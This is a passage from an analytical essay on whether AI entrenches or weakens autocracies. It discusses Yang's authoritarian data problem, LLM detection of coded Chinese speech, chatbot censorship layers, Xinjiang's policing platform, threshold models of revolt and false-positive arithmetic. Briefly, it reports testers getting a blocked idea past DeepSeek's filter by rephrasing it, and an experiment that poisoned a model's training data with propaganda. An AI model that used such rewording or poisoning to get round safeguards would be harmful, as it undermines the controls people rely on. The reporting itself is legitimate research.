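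If AI does centralize information again, radio may be a better guide than social media. In the 1930s, Turner writes, many Americans blamed mass media for Hitler's rise. Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues tested the idea in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015). They found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled the broadcasts, but helped Hitler once he became chancellor and took over the stations.

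The main objection to all these comparisons is that AI can replace people, which no communication technology could. Radio, phones and social media changed what people knew and how easily they could find one another, but rulers still needed people to make arrests and fire on crowds. Amodei warns that AI could remove that need. The history of communication technology is therefore good evidence about AI used for reading, writing and surveillance, which is how governments mostly use it now, but poor evidence about AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials.

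Weapons, which Orwell's 1945 forecast was largely about, may be a closer precedent for that second kind of AI. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it collapsed. Its bombs deterred foreign enemies but did not help the hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991 and couldn't get their own special forces to storm the Russian parliament.

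## Whether censored speech leaves the regime's AI blind

Governments that use AI for political control mostly use it to read what people write. A program that reads for a censor has to learn from examples what dissent looks like, but most people in a dictatorship are careful not to express any. Eddie Yang, the political scientist whose work Roberts cited, calls this the authoritarian data problem. The brittleness view relies heavily on it, because it gives a reason to expect a government's AI to fail specifically in a crisis.

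### How silence spoils the data

A censor's AI is often a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, such as posts to allow and posts to delete. It learns from examples that people have already sorted. Given thousands of complaints about a minister, it learns the wording they share and can then recognize new complaints.

Fear of punishment leaves AI with fewer examples of open criticism to learn from, because people stop complaining about a minister or complain only in mild terms. Deletion alone need not cause this problem, since a company can keep the posts it deletes and train its software on them. Self-censorship is harder to get around because the company can't collect posts that people never wrote.

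In ordinary weeks the gap does little harm, because the posts the program judges are as timid as the ones it learned from. In a crisis, people who had kept quiet start writing what they think. Suppose a program catches 95% of sensitive posts in familiar wording but only 20% of those in unfamiliar wording. In a calm week people write 100 sensitive posts, 95 of them familiar, and the program misses about nine. In a crisis they write 1,000, half of them unfamiliar, and it misses 425. Its catch rate falls from 91% to about 58%, so engineers who had tested it only in calm weeks would overestimate how well it works in a crisis.

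### Yang's experiment

Yang tested the argument on Chinese censorship in a paper he circulated in 2023, while a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company he did not name. This let him approximate the tools that censors use.

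*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censored less accurately where there was already more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy was larger during crises. The abstract of an earlier version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports the same pattern.

In Yang's simulations, giving the model more posts from the same censored source barely helped. A larger sample of censored posts contains more timid complaints, but still none of the kind that people are afraid to write.

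Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added data from a free country, because Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects let the model learn from language that people avoid on Weibo. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how propaganda from autocracies gets into AI built in democracies, while open debate in democracies helps autocracies build AI for repression.

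It is less clear how far foreign text can fix an AI censor's blind spots. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), that imported posts are only partly useful because Chinese speakers abroad use different slang and don't talk exactly as people in China would if they were free to. He advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect their code words.

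The experiment measured how well software sorts posts, which is only indirect evidence about whether a government will fall. One commenter on Farrell's post objected that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 using reports from local officials and informants, and may not need especially good data about public opinion. Another doubted that people reveal their true opinions in a crisis, but this matters less for censorship, because a sudden burst of new slogans would confuse a classifier even if they were insincere.

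### Rulers who believe their own data

A year before Yang's paper, Farrell and colleagues had argued more broadly in "Spirals of Delusion" that machine learning would confirm rulers' false beliefs, partly because officials falsify the data and partly because the software's mistakes can reinforce themselves. If a program wrongly marks a town as disloyal, for example, the police will watch that town more closely, find more offenses there and send back records that seem to confirm the mistake. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists, courts and opposition politicians can expose it, while few people in an autocracy can safely tell the leadership that its software is wrong.

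Yang's results support the claim about bad data, but they don't show that leaders come to believe what the software reports. A failing censor may even leave a ruler better informed, because officials can read the angry posts it missed. Farrell points out that autocrats also run opinion polls that only officials see and set up petition systems, because they know they can learn little from public silence. For the spiral to occur, leaders would have to trust the AI over these other sources, or the same fear would have to corrupt all of them.

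### Models that have already read the forbidden books

Yang's argument applies to a classifier trained on local examples. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text from many countries, and an operator can tell it in plain language what to look for. Global Voices (2025) described a leaked collection of 133,000 pieces of content, with written instructions for language models to classify and rank sensitive material in 38 categories. The collection's exact origin is unknown.

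This is a serious problem for the argument. A model trained on exiles' essays and foreign newspapers has been exposed to plenty of criticism of the Communist Party, even if nobody in China has posted any for years. In effect, its training data already includes the kind of uncensored text that Yang added from Twitter to repair the gap. And an official who wants to suppress a new subject can add a line to the model's instructions instead of collecting thousands of examples.

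In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang wrote that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data won't solve the problem. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where the Chinese Wikipedia is blocked. That encyclopedia has 1.3 million entries, while the government-backed Baidu Baike has over 27 million. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained language software on each encyclopedia and found that the two versions linked words such as "democracy" and "collective action" to very different adjectives.

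Chinese propaganda affects American models too. In an experiment that Good Authority describes, researchers added state-coordinated documents to a language model's training data, and the updated model answered that China was a democratic country. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English.

But a model that repeats propaganda can still spot dissent. It can describe China as democratic and still flag a post calling the country a dictatorship as a breach of the rules. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a small outlet, put hundreds of questions about labor rights to DeepSeek and saw it begin answers, delete them mid-sentence and refuse to continue. The testers inferred that one layer of the system drafted the answer and a separate layer blocked it. If they are right, censorship did not keep the knowledge out of the model.

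Chinese regulation could bring some of the blindness back. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe a national standard for generative AI that tells providers to exclude any training source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information". The same standard requires them to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, so somebody has to write the forbidden questions. That produces sensitive examples without waiting for citizens to supply them. A company could also keep the text it excludes from a chatbot and train a separate censor on it. (Whether such rules make Chinese models worse at other work is a separate dispute.)

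### Newspapers, shrimp and fried chicken

People under censorship also use coded language, which should be the hardest kind of speech for a machine to censor. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested how well five language models could pick out the coded reviews among 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contained coded language. The title comes from restaurant reviews. Said quickly, the Chinese for "not tasty" sounds like the words for "newspaper eat", so a diner can insult the food in a way that the owner and translation software may miss.

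| Model | Share of coded reviews it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

A censor in a crisis would care most about the first column, since wrongly deleting a harmless post harms a government far less than wrongly arresting a harmless person. Catching 92% is enough to stop many puns from getting past the censor, and the model that did it was a small, fast one that newer models have since surpassed.

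The test was easier than a censor's real job, though. Wan and colleagues found many of the reviews by searching for codes already on a list, including some from Chinese social media, and their instructions to the models defined coded language and gave examples. So the results mostly show how well models read codes already in circulation. The models had more trouble when a code looked like normal speech. DeepSeek correctly named the type of code in only 46% of cases where the substitute was itself an ordinary phrase, such as "fried chicken" for "super". *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on disguised insults in Chinese, cites similar trouble with homophones and emoji.

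The evidence on political censorship is also mixed. Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's filter seemed to respond to meaning more than to individual words. The word "strike", for example, could pass or fail depending on the sentence around it. Such a filter would catch someone who merely swapped one word for another, but the testers got a blocked idea through by rewriting it. The filter removed a warning that workers' grievances could bring down the regime, but allowed a remark that slow-cooked soup is safer than a pot on a rapid boil. The rewritten version passed because it no longer mentioned workers or the regime, which also made it much weaker as agitation.

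### What Chinese censors actually use

According to Law's essay, Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo use AI to scan everything first and remove or flag what looks sensitive, leaving the ambiguous cases to human reviewers. Law opposes the Chinese government and hopes the AI will fail, but Ryan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. They found that AI now does much of the work of censorship, while people supply the political and cultural judgment it lacks. Unlike Law, they stress that further advances in AI will probably reduce the need for human reviewers.

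Chinese chatbot companies don't seem to trust their own models to censor. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in two Chinese scripts. All five still relied on old-fashioned blocking outside the model. The services that blocked users' questions did so consistently, but blocking of answers was much less consistent, and sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service withdrew it. Because these filters censor chatbot conversations, they are only indirect evidence of how well AI censors people's posts.

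The human reviewers catch some posts that the software misses, because a person who follows the news can often work out a new joke. They also make the system slower. Software can scan ten times as many posts in a bad week, but a company can't hire and train ten times as many reviewers that quickly. Law therefore expects the system to risk overload during unrest, especially if a weak economy reduces the budget.

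A small example of the delay came in September 2025, when a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" jumped on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user later reported that his joke about immortality never reached the colleague he had sent it to.

They would probably catch up more slowly in Uyghur or Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly to monitor speech in them well, because companies have little reason to build models for such small markets. There is also less text from abroad to fill the gap than there is in Chinese. The data problem may therefore last longest for the people the Chinese government watches most closely, which is presumably why the state is paying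 for models in those languages.

### What people tell a chatbot

Self-censorship on social media might matter less if people confide in chatbots. Someone who would never post about organizing a union may still ask a chatbot how to start one. Ablove and colleagues note that China had more than 600 million users of language models by 2024. Many of the services require a phone number, and mainland numbers are tied to identity cards, so a provider could connect a question to a person. Even when a service blocks a question, the company has usually already received it.

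This could give a government its first record of political curiosity among people who say nothing in public. But users could also start censoring themselves, as on Weibo. A user who watches an answer vanish learns that the topic is dangerous and will probably be more careful next time. Asking about unions is also weak evidence of disloyalty, since the person may only want to recover unpaid wages. Chatbots will help a ruler most if people stay candid after they learn who may be reading, which is far from certain. Location and camera records largely avoid this problem.

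### The first hours of a crisis

In the protests of November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that this signaled dissent without any forbidden words, so software that screened text had no text to analyze. Older classifiers also needed many examples to learn a new form of dissent. A current model that can interpret photographs could recognize a blank sheet as a protest once someone explained what it meant, perhaps in a single sentence, and it might even work this out from the news.

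Chinese companies already make quick corrections of this kind. The China Media Project, which tracks Chinese media, found that chatbots on their developers' own websites and apps use sensitive keywords tailored to breaking stories. Copies that people run on their own computers don't receive these updates.

The claim that censorship generally prevents a regime's AI from detecting dissent looks weak for Chinese, given what language models can now read. The remaining dispute is about speed. If protest can spread as suddenly as Kuran thought, a censor who recognizes a new slogan on the second day may be too late. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost control of his crowd during a single rally. But a government that can't sort dangerous posts from harmless ones can cut off the internet for everybody, which requires no AI.

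In his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, Yang extends his research to language models and argues that authoritarian politics both increases and limits AI's value for repression. To test the crisis claim directly, researchers could take a model from before a wave of unrest, show it the posts in the order people wrote them, and count how many banned posts it missed each hour, with and without new instructions from officials. If the misses stayed high for days, Yang's result would hold for language models too. If they fell back within an hour of the first new instruction, a protest movement that relied on surprise would have about an hour for its posts to be seen.

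## Whether records of behavior tell a ruler what speech does not

The strongest reply to the authoritarian data problem is that passive behavioral data doesn't depend on anyone's candor. People who fear the government can avoid criticizing it for years, but they can hardly go that long without calling anyone, buying anything or leaving home, and a phone company logs their calls as it does everyone else's.

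Records of behavior are good at showing who attended a protest and who is in touch with whom. They are much worse at showing who would join an uprising if others did, and a ruler would need to know that to predict one.

### Presence and contacts

When someone makes a call, the phone company stores both numbers, the time, the length of the call and the towers nearby. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of research on city data, puts the precision of these locations at about 100 meters in cities and several kilometers in the countryside. In a district with 20,000 people per square kilometer, a 100-meter radius contains about 600 people, so a tower record can't distinguish a demonstrator from someone eating lunch in a nearby building.

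Cameras can often identify people who protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow subway's surveillance system identified after he protested alone in 2019. Chinese authorities also tracked down some of the people who joined the protests of November 2022. Masks and phones left at home make this harder, but a government still has a good chance of identifying many of the people who were in a particular square.

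Call logs also reveal social ties. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (2022) describes a study in which people's movements after Haiti's earthquake correlated with the regions they had been calling. Payments can reveal ties too. The American payment app Venmo makes transactions public by default, and *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data* (Stobaugh and Murthy, 2023) describes a tool that used these transactions to identify members of private organizations and guests at private events.

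A call log doesn't show why two people talk every Sunday. They may be plotting, or one may be checking on an elderly aunt. Police can still treat the contact as suspicious, as they did in Xinjiang.

### Guessing what people think

Studies that tried to predict political views from such records have had modest success. Stobaugh and Murthy surveyed Venmo users about their politics and trained software on data from 218 Republicans and 218 Democrats. The software correctly identified a user's gender 91% of the time and their party 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the party. Even this result relied largely on the short notes people attach to their payments, which are a kind of speech.

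*Parsimonious Data* (2017) used Facebook likes to predict how people would vote in a country with many parties, and was right 60% to 70% of the time. It relied on likes of political content, which a careful opponent of a dictatorship would never give. It also warns that studies reporting higher accuracy often used only the most active users. Stobaugh and Murthy cite earlier work on Twitter in which accuracy fell by nearly 30% when researchers moved from politically vocal users to ordinary ones.

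A government could combine location, payments and contacts for hundreds of millions of people, and with current AI it would presumably beat 63%. Finding examples to learn from would be harder. The Venmo study began with people who were willing to name their party, and few opponents of a dictatorship would identify themselves to the police.

Secret opinion surveys might partly fill the gap. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that researchers routinely ask sensitive questions in autocracies, and cites recent evidence that people falsify their preferences less than scholars had assumed. If that is right, a government could survey a few thousand citizens, link their answers to their phone records and use the pattern to infer everyone else's views. A failed protest would supply even better examples, since everyone the police identified there would have shown they were willing to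 act.

Disliking a government is very different from being ready to march against it, and phone records haven't been much help in forecasting marches. *Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data* (2014) searched Rwandan records for abnormal days and picked up a demonstration of about 15,000 people in Kigali in November 2006. The signal was a fall in calls and movement the day after the event. The crowd was protesting against France's call for the arrest of Rwanda's president, so an alarm based on call volume would have treated a rally in his defense like a rally against him.

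### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented case of a state acting on such records is in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles, electricity meters and home visits. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Berlin security company reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app that sends officers the platform's alerts. The table lists some of the triggers for alerts that the company found.

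| Record | What raised an alert | What officers had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Unusually high use | Whether the person had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, owned tools with no household use, or had no explanation |
| Gas station | A driver who was not the car's registered owner | Why the two differed |
| Phone | A number that went "off-grid", or a user who was not its owner | Why |
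| Residence | A move out of the registered area | When, why and with whom |
| Border | A long stay abroad | The reason, and any foreign contacts |
| Family | A relative with a new phone number, or one who had left the country | What the relative was doing |

The app also listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Officers could report people for avoiding their own front door or not socializing with neighbors.

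An alert sent an officer to question the person, fill in a form and decide whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the software could prompt officers to collect information, hold someone for interrogation or make an immediate arrest. According to a leaked bulletin described in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang over six days in June 2017. After checking them, the authorities sent 15,683 to camps and criminally detained another 706, together two-thirds of everyone flagged.

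Few of these people seem to have been dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2020) later obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. Only about 10% were detained for reasons connected to terrorism, according to Apple Daily's *China selects Uyghurs for detention with big data program* (2020), and most of the others had done something lawful and ordinary. *The Karakax List* analyzes a leaked file on 311 people from one county who had been in the camps. All of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not come back.

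Xinjiang is weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests. Human Rights Watch found that much of the region's surveillance platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person. Its researchers couldn't see the central system, so they didn't know how much machine learning it used. The rules detected departures from routine, which the police treated as disloyalty. The government didn't need a list of suspects to be accurate, because it was willing to lock up two-thirds of the people on it.

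The platform also needed a lot of human work. From 2014, Xinjiang's authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. If all of them served at once, there was one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, almost exactly the ratio of spies to citizens in East Germany. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues, however, that AI dramatically reduces the labor of mass surveillance, and newer AI could probably do some of the data entry and interviewing that made up much of the officials' work.

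### How the distortion comes back

People change habits when they know someone is watching. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high-income or intelligent. When the researchers revealed how the app classified people, ordinary prediction methods became 23% less accurate on average.

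Some behavior in the experiment was also much harder to fake than the rest, which would help a surveillance state. Participants could easily send more texts, but they had less control over incoming calls and struggled to change complicated patterns, such as how much the length of their calls varied. A method that gave less weight to the easily faked behavior lost only about 8% of its accuracy. But the participants were trying to win a small prize, and someone trying to stay out of a camp would presumably try much harder.

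Evasion can itself be a signal. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation sometimes improves a prediction, if the people who bother to manipulate are the ones the software is looking for. Xinjiang's police used this idea when they flagged phones that had gone silent. One woman there bought a SIM card with her son's identity card after an official had frightened her about her old number, and the authorities detained them both two days later. She was hiding out of fear, so the police learned only that she was afraid. As a government frightens more people, its police can infer less about any one of them from a silent phone.

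Officials can also distort the records. A meter reading contains no one's opinion, but an officer chooses the explanation for it from a menu and decides whether that explanation sounds suspicious. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who fell short, especially members of ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves. An officer in that position is safer reporting a harmless neighbor than vouching for him. The app recorded officers' locations when they filed reports, which would reveal a visit invented from a desk but not an exaggerated report of a real visit.

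Past police work creates a different error, because it usually supplies the labels from which the software learns. Software trained on a list of detainees predicts whom the police will detain, which may have little to do with who would rebel. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim was released after weeks in a detention center. About a week later, an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to stay away from public places. Another former detainee said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint machines ever since the police took him away. One mistaken arrest can thus mark a whole family, and a program trained on such records would look accurate when engineers tested it against more police records.

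In a crisis, behavior itself changes. A platform that looks for departures from normal life works best while most people are living normally. After a massacre or a bank collapse, thousands of people might turn off their phones, leave town, borrow cars or stop answering relatives, nearly all of them for innocent reasons. The drop in calls and movement after the Kigali march shows a mild version of this. The police would then get the most alerts at the moment they had the least time to check them. (Even in calm times, the rarity of real plotters makes most alerts false.)

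Despite all four problems, records of where people were and whom they contacted remain fairly reliable. A camera image of someone at a rally is still good evidence that he was there, no matter who entered it into the system or how frightened he was. The problems mostly make it harder to infer what people would do next.

### One person in a hundred

Even a government that solved all of this and could measure exactly how willing each citizen was to join a protest might fail to predict one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), defines a person's threshold as the share of a crowd that has to act before he does. The hundred citizens described at the start come from this paper, where they are deciding whether to riot. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them riot, but raising the threshold of 1 to 2 leaves the instigator,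 whose threshold is 0, rioting alone.

The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The crowd stops growing when everyone willing to join at its current size has already joined. The altered crowd stops at one person, because nobody else is willing to join when only one person has.

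Granovetter found the same jump in a less contrived example. He modeled a hundred people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly a hundred. A government that knew the average exactly but the spread only roughly could expect six rioters and face nearly a hundred.

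Who turns up is also a matter of chance. Granovetter imagined a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and drew crowds of a hundred from it at random. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain exactly one but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of them produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city can produce far more. Even if the police knew every resident's threshold, they could not predict from that alone which day a large riot would happen.

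Friendship makes the calculation harder still. A man with a threshold of 50% would stay out of a riot if 48 people in a crowd of 100 strangers had joined. But if he knows 20 of them, 15 of those friends have joined, and he counts each friend double, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, and he joins. Contact records could reveal who his friends are, but they would be much less help in working out how much weight he gives each one.

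The argument relies on Granovetter's assumption that people act exactly when their threshold is reached. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people deviate slightly at random in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone would usually act early and fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1. A government might therefore manage with a rough picture of its population.

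But the same randomness also produces protests without a committed instigator. At one of the noise levels Macy and Evtushenko used, a person waiting for 20% of the crowd to act has about a 2% chance of acting when nobody else has. In a crowd of a hundred such people, there is an 84% chance that at least one does. They call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may help explain the Arab Spring. The person who acts first would not be on any list of radicals, and might not have expected to act any more than the police did.

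### Why revolutions surprise the revolutionaries

Kuran explained where thresholds come from. In his model, a person weighs the social rewards of backing each side against the discomfort of betraying his own beliefs. Let x be his private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and S the share of the public he expects to side openly with the opposition. He joins the opposition when

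F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F and f are the rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with that side's popularity. N is the value a person places on being true to himself. (This F is not the one in Granovetter's rule.) Passive data might help a ruler estimate x, but the decision also depends on S, a belief about other people that can change within hours.

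The Iranian revolution shows how little private information can help a ruler. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. His opponents did not foresee his fall either. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest, so even a perfect wiretap on Khomeini then would have reassured the Shah. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country to take Khomeini in when his French visa ran out.

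Kuran himself has suggested that better information would end such surprises. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, anyone could have seen that the Romanovs were about to fall. That seems too strong, given that Granovetter's two crowds have almost identical preferences but behave very differently. A ruler who could read private preferences would know that he was unpopular and therefore vulnerable. That knowledge would be valuable, since he could make concessions or pay his soldiers more, but he still wouldn't know when the revolt was coming. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare, so an unpopular regime may last for years.

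People may not even have a fixed threshold for acting against the regime that a year of phone records could reveal. In the model that *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies to coups, each person gets a private and slightly inaccurate impression of the regime's strength, and joins if it looks weak enough. A rumor that soldiers have refused an order could change many impressions at once. As Baker, Eltokhy and Guo acknowledge, laboratory tests have given this type of model only limited support, so it is a reason to doubt, but not to rule out, that thresholds are fixed.

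### Stopping the first movers

A ruler doesn't have to predict a cascade if he can prevent it from starting. If the police remove the person with threshold 0 from Granovetter's crowd, nobody riots, although the other ninety-nine are as angry as before. The police need to find only a small number of unusually bold people, many of whom have protested before or have close ties to someone who has. They don't need to know whether the schoolteacher's threshold is 40 or 60. Passive data is well suited to this task, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect.

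The police could also wait for someone to act and then get there quickly, which requires no prediction. If a camera detects three people unfurling a banner and officers can remove them before thirty others see them, everyone else's threshold for joining hardly matters. This is the entrenchment view's best argument about surveillance, at least for protests that begin in a public place under cameras.

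Early arrests may also make later ones easier. In the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a moderate government tightens its punishments step by step, and whether it silences people, and how long that takes, depends on how boldly they keep dissenting. The process is faster when people censor themselves before any punishment. If the police remove the boldest citizens first, those who remain will probably give way sooner.

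The police, however, have to succeed every time. In Granovetter's random crowds, 63% contain at least one instigator. If the police locked up nine in ten of the city's instigators, that would fall to about 10%. But over ten gatherings, the chance that at least one contains an instigator is again 63%, and a large country has far more than ten gatherings a year. Most instigators would find no followers, and the police could break up many of the crowds that did form. Still, locking up instigators lowers the yearly risk of an uprising without eliminating it, and some people will instigate spontaneously, whom nobody could have locked up in advance.

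A ruler who can't tell who would rebel first can detain everyone who might. Xinjiang's government came close to doing this, and by credible estimates held up to a million people in camps. But it was targeting a minority in one region and could draw on the resources of a much larger country. Detaining the same share of China's whole population would mean holding more than 100 million people, many of them relatives of the police and soldiers guarding them.

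## Whether better prediction removes false alarms

A ruler who can't lock up everyone who might rebel has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A predictive system scores each person, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a threat. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real opponents (false negatives) but flagging more harmless people (false positives).

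Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better AI won't end the dilemma. Real threats are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Citizens learn what the police look for and stop doing it, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and inflating threats when they want vigilance.

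Adaptation and distortion are already known from censored posts and phone records. But the point about rare events would hold even if the data were accurate and nobody tried to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

### Ten threats among a million people

Their example is a population of a million that includes ten real threats. Suppose the system flags 99% of the threats (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of other people alone (its specificity). It catches about ten threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has roughly one chance in a thousand of being a threat.

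Before arresting anyone, the police could run everyone the first test flags through a second check that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The table shows what happens if they act only on people whom every check flags.

| Number of checks | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
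| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms and makes the police miss, on average, a tenth of one real threat. So the claim about processing power is too strong. Computing power can't make plotters more common, but if it improves accuracy or allows more independent checks, it can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged. The ruler still has to set a threshold, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats becomes much smaller.

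Repeated checks remove fewer false alarms when they share the same errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people look guilty to any program that reads their records, perhaps because they turned off their phones after an official frightened them. A second check would then still flag about 1,090 innocent people, and a third would flag about 1,000. Two AI models trained on the same police files could easily share errors. Searching a house or questioning a neighbor is more likely to produce independent evidence, but it takes longer and reveals that the police are interested.

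Further checks also can't find anyone the first test missed. If plotters learn to leave their phones at home and the first test's sensitivity drops to 60%, four of the ten never reach the second check. The police can loosen the first test and check more people, but this is practical only if each check takes few resources.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human reviewers become a bottleneck as alerts pile up. If one screening of 1.4 billion people wrongly flagged about 1% of them, it would produce about 14 million false alarms. At an hour per file, reviewing them would occupy 7,000 analysts for a year. Screening everyone weekly would take about 360,000 analysts. AI analysts that can read a file and compare it with other records would remove much of this workload.

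Cheap AI analysts are not necessarily independent, since a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Somebody also has to act on their analysis, and Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime's henchmen can shirk or disobey.

A regime would also struggle to learn how accurate its system is. To measure sensitivity, engineers need a list of real plotters that includes those the system missed, and the police usually discover the missed plotters only when they act. Private vendors can therefore advertise 99% accuracy with little risk of being proved wrong, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say vendors may overstate their products' reliability.

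### How sure a ruler needs to be

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the ruler. Let p be the probability that a person is a threat. Flagging him costs (1 − p) × C(false positive) on average, and leaving him alone costs p × C(false negative). The ruler does better by flagging him when

p > C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative)).

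A ruler who thinks a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm should flag anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a threat. The 10,000 people flagged by the single test have roughly that chance, so he would be nearly indifferent between arresting them all and arresting none. After a second check, arrests would make sense even to a ruler who thought a miss was only a little over ten times worse. Better prediction could make preventive arrests attractive to milder autocrats who would never have locked up 10,000 people to stop ten.

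Stalin and his secret police chief, Nikolai Yezhov, came close to stating their thresholds. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) quotes Stalin telling people in 1937 to report suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time. Yezhov told his officers it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape, which implies a threshold of about 9%. If they meant this literally, both men would have rejected the single test, while two independent checks would have satisfied Stalin and almost satisfied Yezhov. But these were slogans, and the police had quotas to fill, so the threshold in practice may have been much lower.

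Gregory and his coauthors use a simple model to explain why a rational ruler would knowingly punish innocents. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a share θ of the population. If their actual share is α, and a share q of the people whom the police label as enemies really are enemies, the ruler has to remove a fraction of the population equal to

m = (α − θ) / (q − θ).

Suppose 10% of people are enemies of the ruler, and a revolt needs more than 8% of the remaining population. The ruler removes just enough of the people police label as enemies to prevent one. If the police label each person correctly 90% of the time, half of those they label are enemies, and the ruler removes about 5% of the population. If they are right only 70% of the time, he removes about 16%, more people than there are enemies. Better information means fewer victims in this model, but only because it assumes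 arrests create no new enemies.

The officials who set the threshold may have different incentives from the ruler. A local official who would lose his job over a protest, but faces no penalty for a wrongful arrest, will flag far more people than his superiors would want. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle they call "threshold whiplash", in which local officials overreach, anger builds and Beijing abruptly loosens control. They argue that this happened with China's pandemic health codes. A more accurate model wouldn't end this cycle, since the officials would still have the same reasons to overreach.

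### Whether mistaken arrests create enemies

In an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos said that a system might correctly identify 100 threats but wrongly flag 100,000 other people, some of whom become threats as a result. He argued that authoritarian rule depends on people believing the state will leave them alone if they comply.

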